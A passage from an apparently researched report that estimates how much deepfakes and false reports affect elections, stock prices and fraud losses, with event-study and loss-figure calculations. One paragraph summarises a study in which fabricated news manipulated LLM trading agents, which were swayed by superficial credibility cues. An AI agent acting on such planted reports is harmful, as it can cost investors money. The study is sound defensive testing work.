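| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
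|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

The denials worked against text for politicians of both parties and won over some supporters of the other party. In the 2021 experiment, the denials cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to about 33%. They worked against video in only one of four tests.

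It is unclear how much of this dividend comes from deepfakes. Politicians have always denied accusations, and Schiff and colleagues found that alleging misinformation was at least as effective as a plain denial, but did not find it consistently better. The denials did not reduce trust in the media, and only the last experiment clearly found that they reduced belief in the scandal. One experiment found that a fact-check can eliminate the gain.

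The failure against video may not last. The only success came in the later test, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. That test also ran just after the 2022 midterms, when partisan feeling was high, so Schiff and colleagues cannot tell which change explains the success. Both tests predate the AI video tools of 2026.

Voters also doubt genuine recordings, even without prompting. Barari and colleagues showed people a real clip of Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president, and 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed it was real. In Marquart's experiment, which had 788 people in its second wave, calling a real video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility for at least three days but did not change people's views on the policy it discussed.

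*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examined reactions outside a survey by classifying the most-liked comments on two X posts from Sudan's civil war. One post contained an AI-generated recording in which the army's commander seemed to order an attack on civilians, and 9.4% of 106 comments expressed trust in it. In the other, the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Only two of 105 comments (1.9%) expressed belief in his claim.

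This is not an experiment, and popular comments are a poor sample of public opinion. The 9.4% also understates how many people the fake fooled, because Mohamed counted a comment as distrustful if it accepted the recording but rejected the caption. The commenters' reasons are more useful. Many thought the Ardol recording, with its insider jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, was beyond what AI could do in 2023. That argument gets weaker as voice cloning improves, so more people might believe the same denial now.

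### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Experimenters make sure that participants pay attention to the fake. Schiff and colleagues kept participants on the page for at least ten seconds, but a person scrolling through a feed can pass over a fake in one second. Most experimenters also measure opinions within minutes, when the fake is the last thing participants saw about the politician. By polling day, voters have had time to forget the fake and to hear the target's denial, the rival's scandals and news about the economy.

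Attitudes are also an imperfect substitute for votes, because people can think less of a candidate and still prefer him to the alternative. Even direct questions about voting are unreliable. In a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used official turnout records to show that 28% of participants said they had voted but had not.

Random assignment also exposes both the target's supporters and opponents to the fake. Outside an experiment, the fake may circulate mainly among opponents, as the Slovak recording seems to have done on Telegram, and so lose the target few votes.

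Experiments can also understate the effect of a fake. Participants usually see it once, from a source they have no reason to trust, while voters may see it repeatedly and hear it from friends or from politicians they admire. A fake released during a campaign can also force its target to spend days answering it. The effect on voters could therefore be larger than the effect measured in the laboratory, although the reasons for expecting a smaller one seem stronger.

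### From a laboratory effect to an electorate

The 4.5-point fall in Warren's rating is a good estimate to use in the exposure chain because it comes from a large sample and a comparison with people who were shown no fake. It is also an average over everyone who saw the video, so it already accounts for viewers who did not believe it.

Converting ratings into votes takes an assumption about how many voters are close to indifferent. Suppose that 10% of voters rate the two candidates within 10 points of each other, spread evenly over that range of 20 points. Lowering the target's rating by 4.5 points then reverses the preference of 4.5/20 of that 10%, or about 2.3% of the people who see the fake. Each of them moves the margin by two votes, so:

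change in margin (points) = reach × 4.5 × share of the effect that survives until the vote

| Reach | Change in margin if the full effect survives (points) | Change in margin if one-fifth survives (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5.7% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The third row uses the average reach of the six well-known fakes in the 2024 UK survey. The bottom row is closer to an ordinary case, since most fakes in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* had small audiences. If the target's supporters resist the fake, as they appeared to in the Dutch experiment, every figure in the table is too high.

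A reach of 50% would be exceptional for a single fake, but a government or a well-funded campaign might achieve it. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, writes that Hungary saw more deepfakes from governmental actors before its 2026 election than any other EU country had seen. Even if a fake reached that many people and its effect didn't fade, the 2.3-point shift would be only about a quarter of the smallest shift that comparing national polls with the result could detect, though it would be enough to decide many close elections.

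AI accounts for less of the shift if the same lie would otherwise have circulated as text. With the 2.9-point difference between video and text and a reach of 5.7%, AI would account for 0.17 of the 0.26 points. If video and text are equally harmful, it would account for none.

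## The fake Pentagon image of 2023 and other false reports that moved prices

The best-known AI fake to reach the financial markets is a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter (now X) on 22 May 2023. *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) suggests it was possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. False reports that used only words have moved prices much further.

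### From the first post to the denial

The picture showed black smoke rising beside an office building. Experts thought AI had probably generated it, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023), but nobody has identified its maker. It first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted material related to the QAnon conspiracy theory. WSB-TV (2023) names the account OSINTdefender, a self-described intelligence monitor, as the original poster on Twitter.

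Finance accounts soon picked up the story. At 10:06 a.m. Eastern time, 36 minutes after the US stock market opened, @DeItaone shared it with more than 650,000 followers, according to Futurism. This account, better known as Walter Bloomberg, posts market headlines and has no connection with Bloomberg News. Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023) reports that two tweets sent at 10:09 drew over half a million views within hours. The picture also appeared on Bloomberg Feed, an impostor account with a purchased "verified" tick, and on Russian state broadcaster RT's account, which had more than three million followers.

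The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, began falling at 10:06 and reached its low three or four minutes later. By 10:11 it was up for the day again, according to Fox Business' *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter, sparking further AI concerns*. News of the hoax surfaced at about 10:13, and the Arlington fire department denied the explosion at 10:27.

The index therefore recovered 16 minutes before that official denial. Twitter users had raised doubts sooner. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat pointed out that the fence in the picture merged with the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted photographs or eyewitness accounts. One Twitter user withdrew the claim 11 minutes after making it, according to PolitiFact. Traders may also have noticed that no television channel was showing a fire at one of the most closely watched buildings in the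 United States.

### How far the index fell

News reports put the index's fall at 0.15%, 0.26%, 0.29% or "about 0.3%". The figures differ mostly because they are measured from different starting points. Punching Up, a student news site, reported the index up 0.02% for the day at 10:06 and down 0.15% at 10:09, a fall of 0.17%. Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) also gives the 0.02% and 0.15% figures. Fox Business's 0.26% is the change between 10:06 and 10:09. Business Today's 0.29% is the fall from Friday's close to the low, which implies a fall of about 0.31% from 10:06.

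The starting point doesn't fully explain the difference, since 0.17% and 0.26% cover the same three minutes. One figure may be based on the last price in each minute and the other on the highest and lowest prices.

A simple event study compares these falls with normal variation. If the daily standard deviation is 1%, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation over one of the day's 130 three-minute windows is 0.088%. Prices vary more just after the market opens, so the last column uses a standard deviation about 50% higher, 0.13%.

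| Reported fall (%) | Measured from | Fall since 10:06 (%) | Standard deviations, average time of day | Standard deviations, volatile morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Friday's close | 0.17 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.26 | 10:06 | 0.26 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.29 | Friday's close | 0.31 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of a fall of at least 0.26% in a given window is about 1 in 650 under the first assumption and 1 in 40 under the second. With 130 windows a day, a fall this large would occur about once a week even under the first assumption. Real prices also make large moves more often than a bell curve predicts.

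The timing of the fall is better evidence than its size that the false report caused it, because the index started to fall in the minute when the headline reached a large financial audience. MarketBeat's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023), a fact-check by the Associated Press (AP), reports that gold and US Treasury bonds briefly rose, which also suggests that investors were frightened. Fortune (2023) notes that investors were also nervous about the US debt ceiling negotiations, but news about those talks could explain the dip only if it appeared at 10:06 and stopped affecting prices by 10:11. The false report probably caused a fall of 0.2% to 0.3% that lasted about five minutes.

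The picture's contribution is less clear because the event study cannot separate the effect of the image from that of the words. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, quoted in Fortune, attributed the selloff to "unconfirmed reports" of an explosion. A trader could have sold after reading a headline without seeing the image.

### The claim of a $500 billion swing

On the day the fake Pentagon image spread, the Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, tweeted that the S&P 500 had fallen 30 points in minutes, causing a "$500 billion market cap swing". PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) reproduces the tweet. Three weeks later, DW's *AI* (2023) equated a 0.3% fall with around $500 billion. Both figures can be checked against the level of the index, about 4,190 points, and the total value of its companies, roughly $35 trillion.

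| Fall (%) | Index points | Market value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7 | 60 |
| 0.26 | 11 | 90 |
| 0.31 | 13 | 110 |
| 0.72 | 30 | 250 |
| 1.43 | 60 | 500 |

A 30-point fall would have been worth about $250 billion. The newsletter may have reached $500 billion by counting both the fall and the recovery, but the reported percentages imply a fall of only 7 to 13 points, worth $60 billion to $110 billion.

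Investors did not lose even that much, because the figure is the change in the value of all the shares in the index, and almost none of them changed hands during those minutes. People who sold near the low lost money, and the buyers gained the same amount. If investors trade $500 billion of US shares on a typical day, they traded about $6 billion in those five minutes. If the average price was 0.15% too low, sellers lost about $10 million to buyers, plus whatever they lost in futures and options.

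The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists a five-minute dip of 0.3% under the title *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash*. According to notices on the page, AI generated the text and it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry mentions millions of dollars in losses, which is more realistic than its title. The fact-checking site Snopes (2023) rejected rumours that the market had taken a massive hit. A forecaster who relied on the titles in such databases would count the dip as a stock market crash.

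### The hacked accounts of the Associated Press and the SEC

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the AP's Twitter account and falsely announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.9%, according to The Week's *How Twitter fueled a market swoon*. Brown (2013) used his own trading charts in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash!* to show that prices returned to their earlier level within six minutes of the tweet. Most indexes ended the day higher.

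KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets* cites a Reuters estimate that the temporary loss was $136.5 billion. That is not much more in dollars than the Pentagon dip, although the percentage fall was at least three times as large. The companies in the index were worth less than half as much in 2013, so dollar figures make later incidents look bigger.

The next hacked account belonged to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets. In January 2024, the SEC was deciding whether to let exchanges list funds that hold bitcoin. An intruder took over the phone number linked to its X account and, at 4:11 p.m. on 9 January, posted that the SEC had approved the funds. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, denied this on his own account at 4:26 p.m., according to the SEC (2024). Fortune's *The SEC's X account got hacked by a 25-year-old* (2024) reports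 that the false post was online for 25 minutes.

The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Alabama Man in the January 2024 SEC X Hack*. With bitcoin at about $47,000, those moves were roughly 2% and 4%, and they left the price lower than before the post. Some traders may have taken the denial as a sign that approval was in doubt, and others may have noticed how little the supposed approval had raised the price. The SEC approved the funds the next day.

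The hack of the SEC's social media account required a forged identity card, which Eric Council Jr. used at a phone shop to get a SIM card for the victim's number. Fortune's *Alabama man pleads guilty to role in SEC social media account hack* (2025) reports his guilty plea.

### The false report of a tariff pause

The largest of these price moves came on 7 April 2025. US shares had been falling since 2 April, when President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the country's trading partners. At about 8:30 a.m., a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide what he would decide. Later that morning, a headline circulated that misquoted Hassett as saying Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

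*Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the market began to rise at 10:09. The first known post on X followed at 10:11, from Hammer Capital, an account with about 700 followers. Two minutes later, Walter Bloomberg, the account that had spread the Pentagon story, repeated the claim to 850,000 followers. CNBC showed it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a story that cited CNBC. At 10:33, CNBC reported that the White House had called the claim "fake news".

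According to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025), the market gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. If the S&P 500 companies were then worth about $44 trillion, that is a rise of about 5.5%. Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, puts the rise at over 7%, probably because he measured it from the low earlier that morning. By 10:40 the market had lost $2.2 trillion of the gain, and the S&P 500 ended the day about 0.2% lower, as the Irish news site The Journal reports.

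People took higher prices as evidence for the report that had raised them, and this seems to have pushed prices up further. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the Wall Street Journal that the market's movement had helped persuade them that the headline was credible. CNBC's presenters brought up the claim while trying to explain a sudden rally.

Nobody has established where the headline came from. Hammer Capital said trading desks had sent it out at 10:09, which would explain why prices moved before the first known post. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) suggests that someone misinterpreted Hassett's answer. The headline may therefore have been an honest mistake, although it attributed to a named official something he had not said.

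### The fake Eli Lilly tweet

People can also blame a false report for a price change that it did not cause. At 1:36 p.m. on Thursday 10 November 2022, a Twitter account using the drug company Eli Lilly's name and logo, and a tick bought for $8, announced that insulin was now free. Lilly's share price fell the next day, and a tweet claiming that the fake had cost the company billions received more than 380,000 likes. *Does fake news impact stock returns?* (Arcuri, Gandolfi and Russo, 2023) also cites the case and puts the fall in the company's market value at about $22 billion. The company was worth about $330 billion, so even a 5% fall would come to less than $17 billion.

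Mendoza's *A fake Eli Lilly tweet drove its stock down* (2022) reports that Lilly fell by more than 5%, but that its competitors Novo Nordisk and Sanofi also fell, by 5.1% and 4.5%. InvestorPlace's *Why Are Healthcare Stocks Down Today?* reports that Merck, Bristol-Myers Squibb and UnitedHealth each fell by about 4%. These five companies fell by an average of 4.3%, so Lilly's abnormal return was about −0.7%. If Lilly's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% after sector movements are removed, that is about half a standard deviation, which is far too small to detect.

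The other companies' shares more likely fell because investors were moving money out of defensive shares, such as those of drug companies, after mild inflation figures had lifted the S&P 500 by 5.5% on Thursday. InvestorPlace suggests that the fake tweet lowered these share prices too, but UnitedHealth is an insurer, and free insulin would have saved it money. The timing doesn't fit either, because the market stayed open for more than two hours after the tweet on Thursday, and Lilly publicly disowned the message that afternoon. 340B Report's *Fake Lilly Twitter Account Tweets "Insulin Is Free Now"* says that the share price fell within 20 minutes of the tweet, which conflicts with the other accounts.

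The fake may have cost Twitter more than it cost Lilly. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal, Lilly halted all its advertising on the platform the next morning.

### What the five cases have in common

The table compares each price move with the normal variation over a window of similar length. It assumes a daily standard deviation of 1% for the S&P 500 in 2013 and 2023, 3% for the index in the turbulent week of April 2025, and 3% for bitcoin.

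| False report | Price move | Standard deviations | Duration and reversal | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | S&P 500 down 0.9% | About 10 | Full reversal within six minutes of the tweet | Hacked account of a news agency |
| Free insulin, 2022 | Lilly down about 5%, but only 0.7% more than its peers | About 0.5 | No clear effect to reverse | Impostor account with a purchased tick |
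| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | S&P 500 down 0.2% to 0.3% | 1 to 4 | Full reversal in about five minutes | Unknown maker, then finance accounts and RT |
| Bitcoin funds, 2024 | Bitcoin up 2%, then down 4% | About 7 for the rise | Denial after 15 minutes, then a fall below the starting price | Hacked account of a regulator |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | S&P 500 up about 5.5% | About 11 | About nine-tenths reversed by 10:40, half an hour after the rise began | Unknown, then finance accounts, CNBC and Reuters |

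A simple formula helps to explain the differences:

price move = increase in the probability that traders assign to the claim × price change if the claim were true

On 9 April 2025, Trump announced a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day. If the false report two days earlier promised roughly the same thing, the 5.5% rise that followed it means that traders raised their probability of a pause by nearly 60 percentage points. If a real explosion at the Pentagon would have lowered the index by 3%, the 0.3% fall after the fake image means that traders raised their probability of an explosion by only 10 points. Both figures are averages over the whole market, including many traders who had not yet seen the report.

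A false report is more likely to move prices when it comes from a trusted source. The message about the White House came from a news agency's real account, and the one about the bitcoin funds came from a regulator's, so readers had no obvious reason to doubt the source. Hammer Capital had no such authority, but CNBC and Reuters made its claim credible by repeating it within minutes. The fake Lilly account had a purchased tick, which did not give it enough credibility to produce a detectable effect.

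The claims that moved prices most were also plausible. Traders were waiting for the SEC's decision, and the billionaire Bill Ackman had been publicly calling for tariff relief. The report about the White House came eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing. It was much harder to believe that a drug company would give away one of its main products and announce it in a nine-word tweet.

Visual realism seems to have mattered least. The only report known for its picture caused the smallest detectable move, and the other three that moved prices needed no picture. Similarly, Barari and colleagues found that voters believed a text-only scandal about as often as a deepfake video. These five cases cannot show how much a picture adds, because they differ in many other ways and four of them are famous because prices moved.

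The Pentagon picture had visual flaws that doubters could examine, unlike a one-line headline. Hany Farid told the AP that the grass and concrete faded into each other and that the windows did not match those of the real building. Better image generators will remove these flaws, but they will not make it harder to check whether an explosion happened.

How quickly someone can check a claim probably determines how long its effect lasts. Anyone in Arlington could see that the Pentagon was not on fire. It took 15 minutes to correct the claim about the bitcoin funds, and CNBC reported a denial of the tariff pause 24 minutes after the rally began. A false claim about a company's accounts or a drug trial can take months to disprove.

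### Fake articles about small and large companies

The best evidence on slower effects comes from articles that people were paid to write. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) studied 171 articles about 47 companies, by 20 authors who knowingly published false information on financial websites. An industry whistleblower had gone undercover to expose the scheme, and the SEC investigated it. Kogan and colleagues therefore knew which articles were fake, which most researchers studying false news have to guess.

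Abnormal trading volume rose by over 50% more in the three days after a fake article was published than after a genuine one, and the share's own volatility rose by about 40% more. Most of the fake articles praised the company. Among firms no larger than those in the smallest tenth of the New York Stock Exchange, share prices rose by an average of 8% over six months, then lost the whole gain within a year and ended 2.5% below their starting level. Kogan and colleagues found no effect on the share prices of large firms.

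The 8% is an imprecise estimate. If a small company's daily returns have a standard deviation of 4%, the standard deviation over 126 trading days is about 45%, and the average over all 47 companies still has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The articles also weren't the only influence on the price, because small firms tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time as the articles, and insiders positioned themselves to profit. To test the pattern on more data, Kogan and colleagues ran a language-based detector on about 350,000 articles from two websites. It flagged 2.8% of them as fake, and the effects were similar but much weaker.

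Small companies are more exposed to false reports. Few analysts and journalists follow them, so a false claim can go unchallenged for months. Individual investors own more of their shares, and Kogan and colleagues found that trading responded more strongly to fakes where individual ownership was higher. An order of the same size also moves a small company's share price further. If misled readers buy $1 million of shares, that is half a normal day's trading for a company that trades $2 million a day, but only 0.1% for one that trades $1 billion. Professionals who recognise the fake may find it expensive or impossible to borrow the shares they need to bet against it.

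In *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News*, Moss describes a 2018 article about Farmland Partners, a small company that owns farmland. The writer, using the name Rota Fortunae, alleged that the company might have made up much of its earnings and was at risk of insolvency. Farmland Partners called the claims false and materially misleading, but its share price fell by about 40%.

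False stories can also move the share prices of large companies. Arcuri and colleagues collected 149 false stories, all from outsiders, about 77 listed companies in the US and Europe between 2007 and 2019. Most of the companies were much bigger than those in earlier studies. Negative stories lowered share prices in the short term, while positive and neutral ones had no clear effect. It made no significant difference whether a story started on social media or in traditional outlets. The sample came from fact-checking websites, which mostly examine stories that have already spread widely, so the typical false story about a large company probably has less effect.

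Arcuri and colleagues also recount an exceptional case from 2008, in which investors mistook a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company for fresh news. The share price fell by more than 70% before Nasdaq halted trading. It recovered after the company denied the report, but only to more than 10% below where it had begun the day. The article was old rather than fabricated, so the case shows that investors can badly misread a report that was once accurate.

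The most lasting effect of a fake may be on trust in genuine news. After the SEC's investigation of the paid articles became public, investors traded less in response to all articles on the affected platforms, including honest ones. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) puts the decline for small firms at 23.5%. The 2019 version found no similar decline in the response to articles in the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times, which suggests that investors had lost confidence in the platforms and not in news generally.

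### Trading programs that read the news

Evidence from the 2013 AP hack does not fully support the commentators who, both then and after the Pentagon picture, blamed computers that trade on headlines within milliseconds. Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Fortune that the false AP tweet went out at 1:07:50 p.m. and that high-speed trading firms did not react for another 15 seconds. A program reading the tweet directly should have acted much sooner. Hunsader concluded that people made the first trades and that the algorithms then followed the falling prices.

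Other programs may calm the market. Nir Vulkan, an economist at the University of Oxford, told DW that most of the money in automated trading is in strategies that hold positions for much longer, often weeks. These strategies largely ignore a dip that disappears by the end of the day.

Newer trading agents, built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), read news in ordinary language and decide whether to buy or sell. In 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how these agents respond to fabricated reports, using about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US shares. The false news often changed the agent's decision. Superficial signs of credibility mattered more than the content of the claim, and using a more capable model gave only partial protection. Having several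 agents debate the decision helped little, but a hierarchy in which one agent reviewed the others' work blocked more of the false reports.

These tests measured trading decisions rather than prices. Wang and Saxena mostly used one simple agent, and they counted a fake as successful if it changed what the agent bought or sold at all. Whether such mistakes could move a share price depends on how much money the agents control, how many of them read the same report, and how quickly other traders bet against them. Many similar agents acting at once could move the share price of a thinly traded company long before they could move the S&P 500.

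## Impersonation fraud against companies and investors

Impersonation fraud takes money from a particular company or person, so the loss appears in bank records even if no market index changes. A false report that moves prices, by contrast, spreads losses across everyone who trades at the wrong price. The amount stolen through fraud is therefore easier to establish than an effect on votes or prices. It is much harder to work out how much of it criminals would have stolen without AI.

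### Arup's $25 million video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee had suspected a scam when a message arrived about a secret transaction, but stopped doubting it after seeing familiar faces on the call. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. This account comes from Cameron Academy's summary of a CNN article.

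Arup said the theft had not affected its financial stability or operations, and that nobody had broken into its computer systems. The loss was roughly 1% of a year's revenue. No event study could have detected the theft, because trusts own Arup on behalf of its staff and its shares do not trade.

AI probably made a difference in this case, because the employee doubted the written message but believed the call. But the fraudsters might have stolen some of the money without a deepfake, for example by sending the same message to other companies until someone paid.

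### The bogus bid for Touchstone Exploration

AI contributed much less to a fraud against Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas producer listed in London and Toronto. Between May and November 2024, Christopher Woolcott bought almost £70,000 of its shares in his own name and those of his wife and son. He then invented a private equity firm and used it to offer £154 million for the company, about twice its market value.

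The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, investigated Woolcott. The FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* describes false identities and forged documents but does not mention AI. However, the prosecutor told the court that Woolcott had admitted using ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance", according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). His forgeries included a letter from the bank HSBC, which credited the bidder with £217 million in cash, and one from an invented solicitor at a real law firm.

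As far as the court reports show, Woolcott did the rest without AI. He downloaded logos from Google, improvised the signatures and posted the papers from a stationery shop. He wrote from an AOL email address and claimed that malware had disabled his work account. He met Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, at a London hotel, using another false name and a Boston accent. He also joined an investors' chat group, where he planned to leak the bid.

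According to Colliander (2026, *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud*), Baay thought the offer "too good to be true", and the company had already noticed several warning signs when he agreed to the meeting. Touchstone never announced the bid, so there was no price move to measure. A successful leak would probably have moved the share price. If traders had given the bid even a 20% chance of succeeding, the price should have risen by about 20%, or five daily standard deviations for a share that typically moves 4% a day.

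Woolcott received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years, on 10 November 2026, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). Colliander compares him with Jonathan Larmore, a property investor who got five years for a fake bid for the office company WeWork in 2023, although Larmore made no money from it. Convictions are a poor measure of losses because courts also punish frauds that fail.

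### Deepfake investment adverts

Investors lose far more money to fake opportunities than to fake bids. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes "investment clubs" that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives as endorsements. Scammers typically move recruits into a messaging group, where supposed experts recommend an investment. In the cryptocurrency version, scammers show victims invented profits on a fake trading platform, then demand taxes and fees when the victims try to withdraw their money.

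Investment scams with a reported link to AI caused $632 million in losses in 2025, according to the FBI. The total includes scams in which AI only helped write messages, since scammers also use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once. The losses from deepfake adverts alone are unknown.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a New York Times report that Meta ran more than 150,000 political scam adverts "involving deepfakes and misleading paid content" over seven years and earned over $49 million from them. The victims probably lost more than that, since the scammers presumably took in more than they spent on advertising. Some of the adverts may have contained no deepfake.

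### Official loss figures

People reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI in 2025, up 26% from 2024, in about a million complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, counted $15.9 billion in losses from 3 million fraud reports, up from just over $12 billion (*The Rising Scam Economy*, 2026). The two totals overlap because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI.

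The FTC received over a million reports of imposter scams, with losses of more than $3.5 billion, though such scams need not involve AI.

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report. It received 22,364, or 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4% of all losses.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 ($ million) | AI-related losses ($ million) | AI-related share (%) | Change in all losses since 2023 (%) |
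|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3 | +89 |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0 | +3 |
| Romance and confidence | 929 | 19 | 2.0 | +42 |
| Government impersonation | 798 | 7 | 0.9 | +102 |
| Employment | 363 | 13 | 3.5 | +417 |
| All reported internet crime | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3 | +67 |

Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company or its customers into sending money to the wrong account, is the fraud category closest to the Arup theft. The FBI's definition also covers fraud by telephone and video meeting. These losses grew by only 3% in two years, while voice and video cloning became cheaper and better. This is evidence against AI having a large effect on this kind of fraud, although companies may have improved their defences at the same time. Losses to government impersonators doubled, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for less than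 1% of those losses.

A few large cases can dominate the smaller totals. Arup's loss alone equaled more than 80% of the losses the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in 2025. *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported an indictment in New York over AI impersonations of executives and lawyers. The alleged $129 million is more than four times the FBI's 2025 figure, though the scheme targeted businesses worldwide and may have run for longer than a year.

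### Problems with the trend

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label also covers frauds in which AI was only the bait. IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026) describes two alleged scams that took at least $15.3 million from investors using supposed AI trading bots and fake regulatory documents. The FBI would label a complaint that mentioned these AI bots "AI related" even if the scammers had never used AI.

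The count also misses victims who never realise that AI produced a voice or a letter. AI-related investment losses were $632 million, out of a total of over $8 billion. That gap would look the same if most investment scams did not use AI, so it does not demonstrate, as the FBI argues it does, that many victims are unaware of AI's role.

The average AI-related business email compromise cost about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the whole category. AI may help criminals steal larger sums, or companies may investigate large thefts more thoroughly and so find the AI, which would make larger losses more likely to be counted as AI-related.

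The FBI did not count AI-related complaints before 2025, so there is no trend in its data yet. Any future trend will partly reflect what victims know about AI. If the share of AI-fraud victims who mention AI rises from 10% to 20%, the count will double even if the number of victims stays the same.

Reporting habits affect the totals for all fraud too. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 6%, reported losses would rise by 25% with no change in actual fraud. The FBI recorded roughly that increase in 2025. More reporting is unlikely to explain all of it, because the FTC attributes the rise since 2020 largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

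Adjusting for unreported fraud raises the loss estimates but doesn't clarify AI's share. The FTC estimates that fraud cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported amount. The Consumer Federation of America estimates losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both are 7.1 times the FBI's corresponding figures. The AI estimate therefore appears to be the FBI's figure multiplied by the same factor as total losses, with all the faults of the original.

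Fraud was also growing quickly before generative AI became widely available. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of 57% a year. After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, growth averaged 27% a year over the next three years. Even without the complaints that mention AI, reported losses in 2025 would have been 20% higher than all reported losses in 2024.

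### Deloitte's projection of $40 billion

The consulting firm Deloitte (2024) predicted that generative AI could drive US fraud losses from about $12 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Biometric Update quotes a 2023 figure of $12.3 billion, growth of 32% a year and a conservative estimate of about $22 billion.

Cameron Academy presents the $12.3 billion as losses from AI-enabled fraud. That cannot be right, because reported losses from all internet crime in the FBI's 2023 data were $12.5 billion, and AI would have had to be involved in 98% of them. In Equipment Finance News' *Under attack*, Satish Lalchand of Deloitte put the country's 2023 fraud losses at $12.5 billion, and the chart in the Korean edition of Deloitte's forecast lists the FBI's IC3 as a source. The projection therefore seems to cover all the fraud in the FBI's data, whether or not it involves AI.

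The chart has a separate line for losses without generative AI, and the gap between that line and each of the others is AI's predicted contribution. The conservative case already includes some AI fraud, so the line without AI should end below $22 billion. AI would then account for at least $18 billion of the $40 billion.

At the stated growth rate of 32% a year, $12.3 billion becomes $37 billion after four years. Reaching the projected $40 billion would take 34% a year. The table compares the projection with the FBI's later totals, assuming steady growth in both cases.

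| Year | Deloitte, 32% a year ($ billion) | Deloitte, conservative ($ billion) | FBI, all losses ($ billion) | FBI, AI-related losses ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.5 | Not counted |
| 2024 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 16.6 | Not counted |
| 2025 | 21.4 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 0.9 |
| 2026 | 28.3 | 19.0 | – | – |
| 2027 | 37.3 | 22.0 | – | – |

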